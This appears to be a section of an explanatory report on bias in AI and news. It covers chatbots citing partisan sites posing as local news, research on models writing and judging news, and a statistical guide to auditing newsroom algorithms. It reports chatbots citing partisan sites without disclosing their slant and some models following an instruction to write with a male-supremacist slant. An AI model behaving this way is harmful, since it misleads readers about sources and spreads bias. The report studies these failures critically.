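### Partisan sites posing as local news

A misleading name can also affect which outlets a model chooses. In September 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard published an audit of how chatbots used partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. According to Novaknown, 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

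| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a percentage by about four points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order in the middle of the table could easily change in another test. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that repeating one of its chatbot audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because new reporting appears online. Companies also update the models behind their chatbots, so results from September may be out of date by December.

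Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap could come from a preference for the left, or from the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The 48.2% figure may overstate how often these sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard's questions involved the sites it was looking for.

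The sites' names could mislead readers. American Independent Media ran The Alaska Independent and the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran The Alaska Navigator, both new sites that covered Alaska's Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

A month later, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described a network of sites that ChatGPT was citing and Google's products were not. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives details of the test by the American broadcaster NPR. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16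 stories, all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the site.

In Michigan, ChatGPT accepted an unfamiliar name that sounded like a newspaper's, whereas models in the AllSides test gave too much weight to names they knew. Both problems could arise if models judge an outlet largely by how its name looks. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when Khan and colleagues used its full name, but in only 53% when they used its X handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports an earlier NewsGuard audit in which models sometimes confused established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them.

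Ordinary search results are a useful baseline for these audits. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots repeated or failed to challenge false claims less often than search engines returned only false information. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. Running the election questions through search engines too would show whether the chatbots picked the partisan sites or passed on what search returned.

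### Is preferring reputable outlets bias or judgment?

A chatbot that ignored where its information came from would have cited the Kalamazoo Beacon even more readily. Human editors use an outlet's reputation all the time, and there is a good reason for it. Suppose the Courier reports that a council voted to close a swimming pool, the Gazette reports that it voted to keep it open, and nobody can check before the deadline. If the Courier is right about such things 95% of the time and the Gazette 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the Courier is the one that's right is

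(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%

Ignoring the names would reduce this to a coin toss.

The argument is weaker if both papers report the same facts. The Courier's record then gives no reason to think its article is better written, and the model can read the text itself. Khan and colleagues tested roughly this case, and the names still changed the choice. An outlet's record may justify some preference, because it is evidence about details the model can't check, such as whether a quotation is genuine. But it can't justify letting the name outweigh obvious differences between articles.

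It is still unclear whether the models' preference follows reliability or politics. The left-leaning outlets in the study included the Associated Press and NPR, and the right-leaning ones included Breitbart and the Epoch Times. Accuracy alone could explain a preference for the first pair, but the lists also contained Salon on the left and the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages on the right. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records for accuracy would help settle this.

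The best source also depends on the subject. When the researchers had models choose research papers for a seminar, the models preferred papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons on medicine but only 19% on computer vision. Their choices of news depended less on the subject. A local paper may be a better source on a town's budget than a famous national one, so a model that always favours the national paper may choose the less expert source because it is better known.

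The models gave different weight to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt stated the year it was founded or the number of years since then. This is hard to defend, because the two mean the same thing.

Conservatives reasonably worry that models trained on other people's opinions of the press will inherit those opinions, but a single citation may not be good evidence of this. Fox News reported complaints that chatbots rely on left-wing media, and described a ChatGPT answer about old Reddit posts by Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. ChatGPT's first source was a Bangor Daily News article about how Republicans were going through the posts. A Maine newspaper is an obvious source for a Maine election. Fox's stronger point was that the answer concentrated on the Republican attacks and didn't tell readers what Platner had written.

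Scale is a further reason for concern, even if each choice is defensible. When one editor distrusts a small newspaper, it loses one chance of publication, and another editor may disagree. The models with strong preferences in the study mostly shared the same ranking, so an outlet that ranks low with one chatbot may rank low with the others too. A new outlet would then struggle to gain the readers and citations that could improve its reputation, even if its reporting was good.

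Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, but they argue that users should be able to see and adjust them. As a modest start, chatbots could tell readers who owns the sites they cite, including both the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator. This would not require agreement about which outlets deserve trust.

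## Bias in news written or judged by language models

A language model that writes an article or headline selects which people to mention and how to describe them. Newsrooms can also use one to judge which events deserve a story. Researchers usually look for bias by comparing a model's text with journalists' text or by running paired-input tests.

### One model trained on CNN and Fox News

The most direct way to test whether skewed news produces skewed text is to train the same model on different outlets and compare what it writes. In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 and transcripts from CNN and Fox News. They collected transcripts from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned abortion or immigration, and drew 500 at random for each network and topic. They trained GPT-2 further on these, then prompted it with the single word "abortion"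 or "immigration" to produce an equal number of articles.

Three graduate students read articles written by humans and by machines and judged each one's tone and whether it contained bias. One passage they counted as biased blamed an "immigration mess" on "illegal aliens".

| Share of articles | CNN, human | CNN, GPT-2 | Fox, human | Fox, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: biased against women | 17% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
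| Abortion: negative tone | 17% | 17% | 31% | 21% |
| Abortion: positive tone | 3% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Immigration: biased against immigrants | 24% | 17% | 33% | 23% |

GPT-2's articles were no more biased against women than the human-written ones and somewhat less biased against immigrants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The published test statistics match samples of only about 70 articles per group, so a gap would have to reach roughly 13 to 15 percentage points to be significant. The Fox version of GPT-2 wrote only about four more articles biased against immigrants than the CNN version did.

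The networks' subject matter carried over more visibly than their slant. On abortion, the Fox version wrote more about law and the Catholic Church, and the CNN version wrote more about women's rights. Both versions mostly kept to their network's most common themes and dropped less common themes such as the controversy over selling fetal tissue and complaints that the media were unfair to Republicans. A viewpoint already uncommon in an outlet's coverage could disappear from its machine-written news.

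The most lopsided result was for race. White-related words made up 39% of the words for ethnic groups in CNN's transcripts and 75% in the CNN version's immigration articles. For Fox, the share rose from 37% to 69%. Words for Asian people fell to about 1% in both versions. However, the word count may have included the "White" in "White House", which would be common in short articles about a president's immigration policy.

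The comparison with human news has other weaknesses. The transcripts were five to nine times as long as GPT-2's articles, so they had more room for a biased remark. The researchers report no results for GPT-2 without the extra training, which would show how much of the cheerier tone came from the model itself. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found that six other language models also wrote news with more joy and less fear and disgust than journalists, so the tone may have little to do with CNN or Fox. In the GPT-2 study, the methods mention training two models but the results compare CNN and Fox versions on two topics, so the exact set-up is unclear.

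The study is therefore weak evidence for or against political slant. Feng and colleagues experimented with partisan training text and found small but fairly consistent shifts in classifiers. Their results are a better guide to how much slant a model picks up from its training text.

### Articles written from a headline

Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, tested seven models on 8,629 headlines from the New York Times and Reuters. They chose articles from December 2022 to April 2023 to try to keep them out of the models' training data. Each model wrote an article from each headline, and the researchers compared it with the original.

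One measure is the share of gendered words that are female. If the original article has six female words and four male ones, and the model's article has three and seven, the shares are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The first two columns below give the average size of such gaps, regardless of direction. The last two show whether the share of racial words referring to Black or White people rose or fell.

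| Model | Gap in gendered words | Gap in racial words | Change in Black share | Change in White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 24.1 | 37.4 | −11.7 | +20.1 |
| GPT-2 | 32.0 | 40.3 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | 18.6 | 26.6 | −4.1 | +4.7 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 16.9 | 24.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| Cohere | 19.7 | 26.7 | −2.7 | +2.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 23.0 | 29.1 | −2.8 | +2.7 |
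| ChatGPT | 15.4 | 23.3 | −1.9 | +2.4 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that every model discriminated against women and Black people. The large gaps in the first two columns don't establish that, because two reporters given the same headline would also write about different people. The changes in the last two columns are better evidence. All seven models wrote relatively less about Black people and more about White people, though the change for ChatGPT was about two points.

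The evidence on women is harder to interpret. Among originals that contained female words, ChatGPT's version had a lower female share 57% of the time and Grover's 74%, but even an unbiased model could score 50% on this measure. Suppose a headline doesn't reveal the main person's gender, and the reporter and the model each write about a woman half the time. When the original is about a woman, the model's version will have a lower female share half the time and never a higher one. ChatGPT's 57% therefore suggests a much smaller bias than it seems to, while Grover's 74% is more convincing evidence of bias.

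The sentiment results also fit poorly with the claim of discrimination. ChatGPT's sentences about women were more negative than those in the original in 39.5% of articles, and equally or more positive in the other 60.5%. The figures for Black people were almost the same.

The researchers also told the models to write as a journalist who believed in "Androcentrism", which ChatGPT described as a belief in male superiority. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests, and the other models refused none. When ChatGPT did comply, it followed the instruction more closely than the other models did. The proportion of its articles with a smaller share of female topics than the original rose from 26% to 60%. A model that interprets instructions more accurately will also follow bad ones more closely, though some of the rise could come from which headlines ChatGPT accepted.

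### What newer models do

All seven models are long out of date, and repeats of the headline test on current models are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from related tasks. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared what models reported about gender in 22 social roles with the characters they wrote for entertainment media. The models' direct answers broadly matched survey responses from four countries. But the media they generated in local languages included more men than those answers implied, close to the 75% male share that earlier studies found in film and television. If news writing works the same way, asking a model about gender balance would be a poor way to predict the balance in its articles.

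*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested whether six models would change their verdict on whether a political statement was true if only the gender in the speaker's job title changed. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and which two versions of the title were compared. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had the highest rate, but it flipped about equally often for every pair of versions, which looks more like general instability than prejudice against one gender. But five of the models also changed their verdicts significantly more often in one direction than the other, which instability alone can't explain.

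### Which missing people deserve coverage

American news media have long given more attention to missing White women and girls, especially young, attractive and middle-class ones, than to other missing people. The journalist Gwen Ifill called this "missing white woman syndrome". In 2021, the disappearance of Gabby Petito, a young White woman, received intense coverage, while few people heard about Daniel Robinson, a Black man who had gone missing earlier that year.

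*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models would repeat this pattern. Each model played an assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. It received 20 fictional missing-person cases and picked a few, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so a preference for one group couldn't be explained by its cases being more newsworthy.

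When the descriptions stated race, seven of the eight models chose cases labelled "Black" more often than those labelled "white". GPT-4o chose the Black cases about twice as often. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two almost equally. When the researchers added more groups, most models picked Black cases most often, then Latino, White and Asian ones.

This preference largely disappeared when only a name signalled the person's race. GPT-4o and Mistral Large still favoured Black names, but for most models the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the cases included both a name and a label, the strong preference returned. A paired-input test that changes only names could therefore miss a large racial effect when a newsroom's source material, such as a police notice, states race directly.

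The models did share one part of the human pattern, a preference for female cases. These made up about 60% of their choices but only half of all cases. The preference applied across racial groups and was no stronger for White women. Long and colleagues point out that this preference isn't obviously a bias, since a missing woman may be at greater risk of violence.

The preference for Black cases may come from later training that aims to prevent discrimination but overcorrects. The models may also associate the label with greater vulnerability, or have learned that racial gaps in coverage are a matter of public interest. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

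A model makes this choice without data on which cases the newspaper has already covered, and the same tendency put Asian people last. The result is therefore an unreliable correction for years of neglect, though an editor might welcome it as one. A newspaper that wants to correct its own record could count its past coverage and set a policy. It could also hide race from the model during the ranking.

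How often other groups were chosen depended heavily on the model. About 75% of the people Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose were children, compared with about 25% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o almost never chose anyone aged 65 or over. Hints of foul play, which usually attract journalists, had little effect on any model's choices.

### Headlines about a false claim in Springfield

During a presidential debate on September 10, 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, used coverage of the claim to test how models write headlines. They took one article from each of 14 outlets, including Fox News, Reuters, the Guardian, three Ohio newspapers and the Haitian Times, and had five models write headlines for each article using 12 versions of the prompt. Some versions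 asked for a "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative" headline, and some asked for Associated Press style.

The researchers measured partisanship by placing each headline's embedding on a line between a typical far-left and a typical far-right headline. The scores correlated fairly well (0.76) with the researchers' own ratings.

| Model | Says the claim is false | Only implies it | Doesn't correct it | Strengthens the original's slant | Reverses it |
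|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 20% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 31% | 13% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 32% | 18% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 27% | 25% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 31% | 23% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The models mostly preserved the original headline's slant. They strengthened it significantly in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The test used only 14 articles about one event, so the ranking of the models could easily change on another story.

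Overall, 18.5% of the models' headlines didn't correct the false claim. At least four of the 14 original headlines, or 29%, didn't dispute it either, so the models may have corrected it at least as often as the journalists did. One of those four was the Toledo Blade's headline about another Ohio town's efforts to welcome immigrants, where a correction would have been out of place. Raman and colleagues list a model's headline about that town among their examples of failing to correct.

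A larger change was in how often headlines named the group Trump had attacked. Only two of the original headlines mentioned Haitians, while the others referred to immigrants or migrants, or named no group. The models' headlines mentioned ethnicity more often, by 58 to 69 percentage points. Naming Haitians makes a headline more precise, since the rumour was about them, but it also repeats the link between Haitians and eating pets. The link is most harmful when the headline doesn't say that the claim is false, and 52% to 73% of such headlines named the group.

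### Rewriting headlines to win trust

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether language models, which can write slanted headlines, can also remove the slant from existing ones. They ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. They used ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. Out of 20 headlines in an earlier test, these were the ten that conservatives had trusted least.

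In the first experiment, o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones. For example, "attack" became "criticism". Each of 176 Republicans then saw all ten headlines, with the original or rewritten version of each chosen at random. In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences and present the issue differently. The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

The researchers also had o3-mini predict the results by answering the same questions in the role of each participant, using details such as the person's age, race and trust in the media. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' average ratings on seven-point scales.

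| Conservatives' rating | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: model's prediction | Reframing: people | Reframing: model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

Swapping words had no detectable effect on people. Reframing increased conservatives' trust by about a third of a point and made them more willing to consider the article's view. Liberals didn't object to the reframed headlines and trusted them slightly more than the originals.

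The model predicted that the ineffective word swaps would work on every measure, as did five other OpenAI models. For reframing, the predictions had the right direction but greatly overestimated the drop in perceived bias. Their overestimate for trust was small enough to be due to chance. The models also predicted the largest effect among people with a strong political identity, but people who distrusted the media responded most. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures of reframing.

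A newsroom that relied on a model to check its own rewrites would probably have adopted the word swaps, yet automated evaluation is common. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news from social media discussions, flags biased sentences and offers neutral replacements. The replacements lowered a bias detector's scores by 82% to 92%, depending on the method, but nobody asked readers whether they noticed a difference.

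### When removing slant removes facts

The reframed headlines in Feroz and Kunst's second experiment changed the content as well as the tone. MSNBC's original headline called Trump's order on the Civil Rights Act "a license to discriminate". The reframed version said the order was "viewed as permitting discrimination", but did not specify who held that view. The original subheading said the order made it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring. The reframed subheading said the order's purpose was to simplify hiring regulations, with discrimination as a possible result.

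Conservative raters who compared the reframed headlines with the originals found a changed factual claim in 38% of their judgements, compared with 24% for the word swaps. Feroz and Kunst argue that such changes didn't drive the increase in trust, because the effect stayed the same after they controlled for each pair's similarity in meaning. That check is weak evidence because each headline appeared in both forms at random, so its similarity score had almost no connection with which form a participant saw. A better test would compare the increase in trust for the most and least faithful rewrites, using far more than ten headlines.

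Another reason for caution is that the instructions told the model to match "a conservative communication style", not to be neutral. Conservatives may have trusted the rewrites partly because the wording was slanted towards them. Feroz and Kunst acknowledge that reducing partisan cues doesn't make a headline more accurate, and that the same method could make people more receptive to false stories.

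Two headlines from the Springfield coverage show which loaded words an editor might cut and which they might keep. The Guardian wrote that Trump "rambles falsely about immigrants". "Rambles" is a judgement about how he spoke, and a news report loses little without it. "Falsely" states something that reporters had checked, and removing it would leave readers less informed. The Haitian Times called the claims "racist", which is harder to classify. The word expresses a moral judgement, but it also identifies an old stereotype that some readers might not recognise. Newspapers disagree about when to use it in news reports, so an editor should make that decision rather than a program that scores emotional language.

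Automatic checks can easily miss the loss of a word like "falsely". *AutoJourn* measures whether rewriting preserves content partly with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the correct version of a sentence is "The mayor falsely said the swimming pool was losing money", and the software drops "falsely". The remaining nine words all match, so the score is

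2 × 1 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.95

out of 1, even though readers would now think that the mayor might be right. A safer check would list what the original asserts, who asserts it and how certain it is, and have an editor confirm that the rewrite keeps all three.

Reframing the headline of an opinion column can also misstate whose view it expresses. Changing "is" to "viewed as" attributes the columnist's argument to unnamed others. A newspaper that wants to reach sceptical readers could keep the columnist's headline and add a neutral line describing the subject.

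## How to audit an editorial system

An audit feeds a system chosen inputs, or records what it does in ordinary use, and compares the results with a standard. Suppose the local paper in the town of Ardens and Brells wants to audit the tagger that fills its crime page. It could work through eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the possible harm. The tagger decides whether a story is about crime, and a wrong tag can put a school concert on a page of burglaries.
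2. Choose the groups and the baseline. For wrong tags, the paper might require equal false positive rates. For the page's overall mix, it might use each group's share of the stories that really concern crime.
3. Inspect the training data. Editors count the stories about each group and how many carry the tag, then reread a sample to see whether earlier staff applied it evenly.
4. Test the model. They swap the names in recent stories and use a tool such as LIME to find the words behind the strangest results.
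5. Observe the live system. They save the crime page every day for a few weeks, because staff may remove the tagger's mistakes or add their own.
6. Judge the gap. They check whether chance could explain it and whether it is large enough to matter.
7. Repair the cause, which may be the training data, the threshold, the editors' habits or something else.
8. Test again, on stories that played no part in the repair.

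The newspaper should decide how large a gap it will accept before it sees any results, because afterwards people tend to find reasons why their system's gap is tolerable. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, treats setting a target as a separate step and notes that the target can be absolute or relative. Error rates of 8% and 12% differ by four percentage points, and the second is one and a half times the first. Rates of 0.2% and 0.3% have the same ratio, but the difference is one extra mistake in a thousand stories.

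Repair can also mean giving up a tool. The Dutch broadcaster NPO abandoned software that translated Dutch into Arabic and Chinese because the results were unreliable, according to Sharma. Reuters noticed gender bias in its translation models and has been trying to fix it with a different tool, small models of its own, and a language model that checks the translated copy for mistakes.

The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *How to conduct a DIY algorithm audit* describes a shorter audit that journalists can do from outside, without programming. The journalists define what an unbiased result would look like, run the same searches at set times in a browser with no history, save dated screenshots, and sort the results into categories. In 2019, Matt Tracy of Gay City News recorded Google News results on LGBTQ topics for five days and reported that Google prioritized fringe anti-gay websites. Five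 days of screenshots can show that such sites appeared prominently, but can't show why they did.

### What each design can prove

| Design | What it can establish | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inspection | What the system had the chance to learn | The model may not have learned it |
| Paired-input test | Whether a name, group word or source label changes the output | Unrealistic inputs or prompts |
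| Scraping (copying web pages automatically) | What a site showed at recorded times | Personalised pages may look different |
| Sock-puppet audit | How a system responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | Artificial readers may not behave like real ones |
| Data donated by readers | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unlike other readers |
| Randomised test inside a company | What the system changed for real readers | The company decides what to measure and publish |

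Auditors can also read the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists this among six methods of auditing algorithms and recommends it for finding out what a system is meant to optimise. But if a tagger learned from examples, its code would be much the same whether or not it was biased.

Paired-input tests take little effort to run and give the clearest evidence that a name matters, but it's easy to write bad ones. If an auditor gives a Brell name to the priest in a story about an Arden festival, the tagger may be reacting to a combination that never occurs in the newspaper. Prompts for language models need the same care. When models chose which missing people deserved coverage, for example, stating a person's race had a much larger effect than implying it with a name. A newsroom should therefore test with its own stories and the exact prompt its staff use.

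In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts pose as readers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that real users' habits don't affect the results, so auditors can see what an algorithm does by default. It describes a 2021 audit in which Bandy and Diakopoulos built accounts to resemble people from different Twitter communities. The algorithmic feed showed those accounts more niche partisan sources and fewer bipartisan ones.

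Puppet accounts may not be shown what real people in those communities would see. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a comparison with real users, nobody can tell whether a puppet's results apply to anyone else. Few people behave like an account that opens every left-leaning story at three-second intervals. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, lists other common weaknesses: results that are hard to reproduce and soon out of date, oversimplified profiles, and a focus on America and the English language.

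Auditors have begun to use language models to make the artificial readers more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) took its readers' characteristics from survey data and used a language model to generate their behavior. It compared versions of the same reader so that the model's own biases would cancel out. This works as long as the model clicks in the same way in both versions. Once the two feeds differ, the clicks will probably differ too, and a model that clicks on political posts unusually often could turn a small initial difference into a large one.

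With data donations, auditors don't have to invent user behaviour, because volunteers share what they actually saw. But the same researchers note that these audits are hard to expand and that auditors can't rerun a person's history with one detail changed. If conservative volunteers see more conservative news, the cause may be the recommender or their own choices.

Random assignment can separate the two, and outsiders can sometimes arrange it themselves. An auditor could ask a random half of the volunteers to switch off personalisation for a month, then compare what the two halves saw. In the summer of 2023, researchers ran a similar seven-week experiment with American users of X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions on policy and current political news in a conservative direction but had no significant effect on partisanship. A sock-puppet audit could not have found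 this because artificial accounts have no opinions.

Companies can run randomised tests most easily, but their records have gaps too. Park warned that the app's logs did not capture everything readers saw, that clicks are an incomplete sign of attention, and that a variety of publishers is not the same as a variety of political views. Internal auditors who counted publishers could find a healthy mix even if they all supported the same party.

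### Is a four-point gap more than chance?

Suppose the paper's editors check 400 stories about Brells and 400 about Ardens, none of which concern crime. The tagger has wrongly flagged 32 of the Brell stories (8%) and 48 of the Arden stories (12%). If the stories are independent of each other, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

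√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.0212

or 2.12 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way from the observed gap of 4 points, so it runs from about −0.1 to 8.1. The result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

The sample is too small to show whether the tagger treats both groups equally. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of eight points, twice what the editors saw, so it would be a mistake to report equal treatment.

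To choose a better sample size, the editors need to decide which gap they want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 8% and 12%, the number of stories per group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.04² ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 400 stories per group, the first audit had about a 47% chance of finding such a gap.

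Checking the 1,760 stories in the larger sample would take an editor about 59 hours at two minutes each, plus the time spent on crime stories that turn out not to count towards the false positive rate. Detecting a gap half as large would require roughly four times as many stories.

Even 880 may be too few if many of the stories cover the same events. If the tagger wrongly flags one report on a football match because of a team's nickname, it will probably flag the next nine as well. Suppose stories come in batches of ten and the correlation between errors in the same batch is 0.2. The sample's effective size is then its actual size divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so 400 stories provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. Sampling only one story from each event avoids the problem.

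A paired-input test can reveal more with fewer stories. Suppose the editors run each of 400 harmless stories through the system twice, once with Arden names and once with Brell names.

| | Flagged with Brell names | Not flagged with Brell names |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with Arden names | 24 | 24 |
| Not flagged with Arden names | 8 | 344 |

The tagger flags 48 stories with Arden names and 32 with Brell names, the same four-point gap as before. But only the 32 stories whose tag changed with the names are evidence of the names' effect, and 24 of those changed to the Ardens' disadvantage. The 95% interval now runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The editors could also include stories they hadn't checked, because the correct tag is the same under either name.

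This test doesn't replace the first one, because it would miss wrong tags caused by the nickname of the Ardens' football club. If the first test shows a gap and the second doesn't, the editors should look for words other than names.

After a repair, the paper needs to test the tagger on new stories. Suppose it checks another 880 per group and finds an error rate of 8% for both. The interval for the gap is then about 2.5 points either side of zero, so the paper can reasonably rule out a gap as large as the old one, but not a gap of two points. It should also check how many real crime stories the tagger misses, because an engineer could remove the false alarms about Ardens by lowering the scores of all stories about them.

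### Testing many groups and combinations

A town with five ethnic groups has ten pairs to compare. Even if the tagger treats everyone equally, each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a significant gap by accident. If the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Comparisons that share a group are not fully independent, so the true figure will differ somewhat, but an auditor who tests enough groups will probably find an apparent disparity by chance. The same applies to testing many tags, thresholds or time periods and reporting only the worst result.

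The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each gap must meet a 0.5% standard. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 8% and 12%, the paper would need about 1,490 stories per group instead of 880. It could save work by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance and treating any other gaps as ones to investigate further. If one of those looks serious, the editors can test it alone on fresh stories at the 5% standard.

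Testing combinations of groups, such as Arden women, can reveal bias that separate tests of race and gender miss. Suppose the sample contains equal numbers of stories about men and women in each group, and the false positive rates are as follows.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardens | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Brells | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Both groups | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The tagger makes three times as many mistakes about Arden men as about Arden women, but comparing Ardens with Brells shows no gap, and neither does comparing men with women. A sample of 1,760 stories has 440 for each combination of group and gender, which is plenty for detecting an eight-point gap between two combinations. The chance of detecting a four-point gap is only about 50%.

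Error rates are even harder to measure for small minorities. If the paper published only 60 harmless stories about a third group last year and the tagger flagged none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. The paper could pool several years of stories, at the risk of mixing old vocabulary with new, or put the group's names into other stories and run a paired-input test. If neither gives a clear answer, it should report the uncertainty rather than fold the group into "other", where averaging could hide a serious problem.

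### Who counts as a member of which group

All these calculations assume that the editors know whom each story is about. The best way to find out about readers and staff is to ask them. For people in the news, an auditor can use their public statements about themselves or a biographical database, as Twitter's researchers did when they tested photo cropping. Auditors with thousands of stories often use software that guesses from names or faces instead.

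In a paired-input test, the auditor only needs names that people associate with a group, because the test measures the system's response to that association. Names are less reliable for counting how many Ardens appear in the archive, because the count depends on which group each person belongs to. Some Ardens have names more common among Brells, people change their names when they marry, and a first name may be a woman's in one country and a man's in another. The auditor also cannot tell from a name or a face that someone is non-binary.

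Face software can make its worst errors with the groups an audit is supposed to protect. Sharma describes how the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that one system could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini attributes the persistent misgendering of Black women, including Michelle Obama and Serena Williams, to gaps in training data. Suppose an auditor uses face software to count the people in a picture archive that shows 100 Black women and 100 Black men, and the software labels 20 of the women as men. The auditor will report that women are 40% of the Black people pictured, when the true share is 50%.

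Random mistakes usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 12% for Ardens and 8% for Brells, but one in five of the people labelled Arden is really a Brell, and vice versa. The audit will then measure

Ardens: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%

Brells: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 12% = 8.8%

The four-point gap has shrunk to 2.4 points, so the paper would need about 2,450 stories per group to detect it, instead of 880. If the editors check the labels for a random sample and find that a fifth are wrong in each direction, they can estimate the true gap by dividing 2.4 by 0.6.

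That correction fails when the labelling errors are correlated with the tagger's errors. Name software is most likely to recognise Ardens who have the most distinctive Arden names. If the tagger also reacts most strongly to those names, the audit will exaggerate the gap for Ardens as a whole. Using the same language model to label groups and to audit another model's output carries a similar risk, since both models may have learned the same stereotypes.

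Political leaning causes more confusion because the term can describe a person, a text or an outlet. An auditor can record a politician's party, ask readers how they vote, and have raters with different politics judge articles without seeing where they appeared. Substituting one of these measures for another can mislead, since a left-wing columnist, for instance, can write a neutral report on a football match. Inferring people's politics from their posts also works badly for those who rarely post about politics.

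European data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals people's ethnic origin or political opinions, so records of readers' race or politics are more sensitive than records of their gender. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, raises concerns in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) about the accuracy of what recommenders infer about people. A newspaper that guessed every reader's ethnicity for an audit would create the same problem. It would avoid this by asking a panel of volunteers instead.

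### Getting access to the system

A newsroom can run every test described above on a tagger it built itself, but if it bought the tagger, it depends on the seller. Published error rates by race, gender or politics are hard to find for newsroom software. Even for Perspective, which anyone could test by sending it text, Jigsaw never documented the raters.

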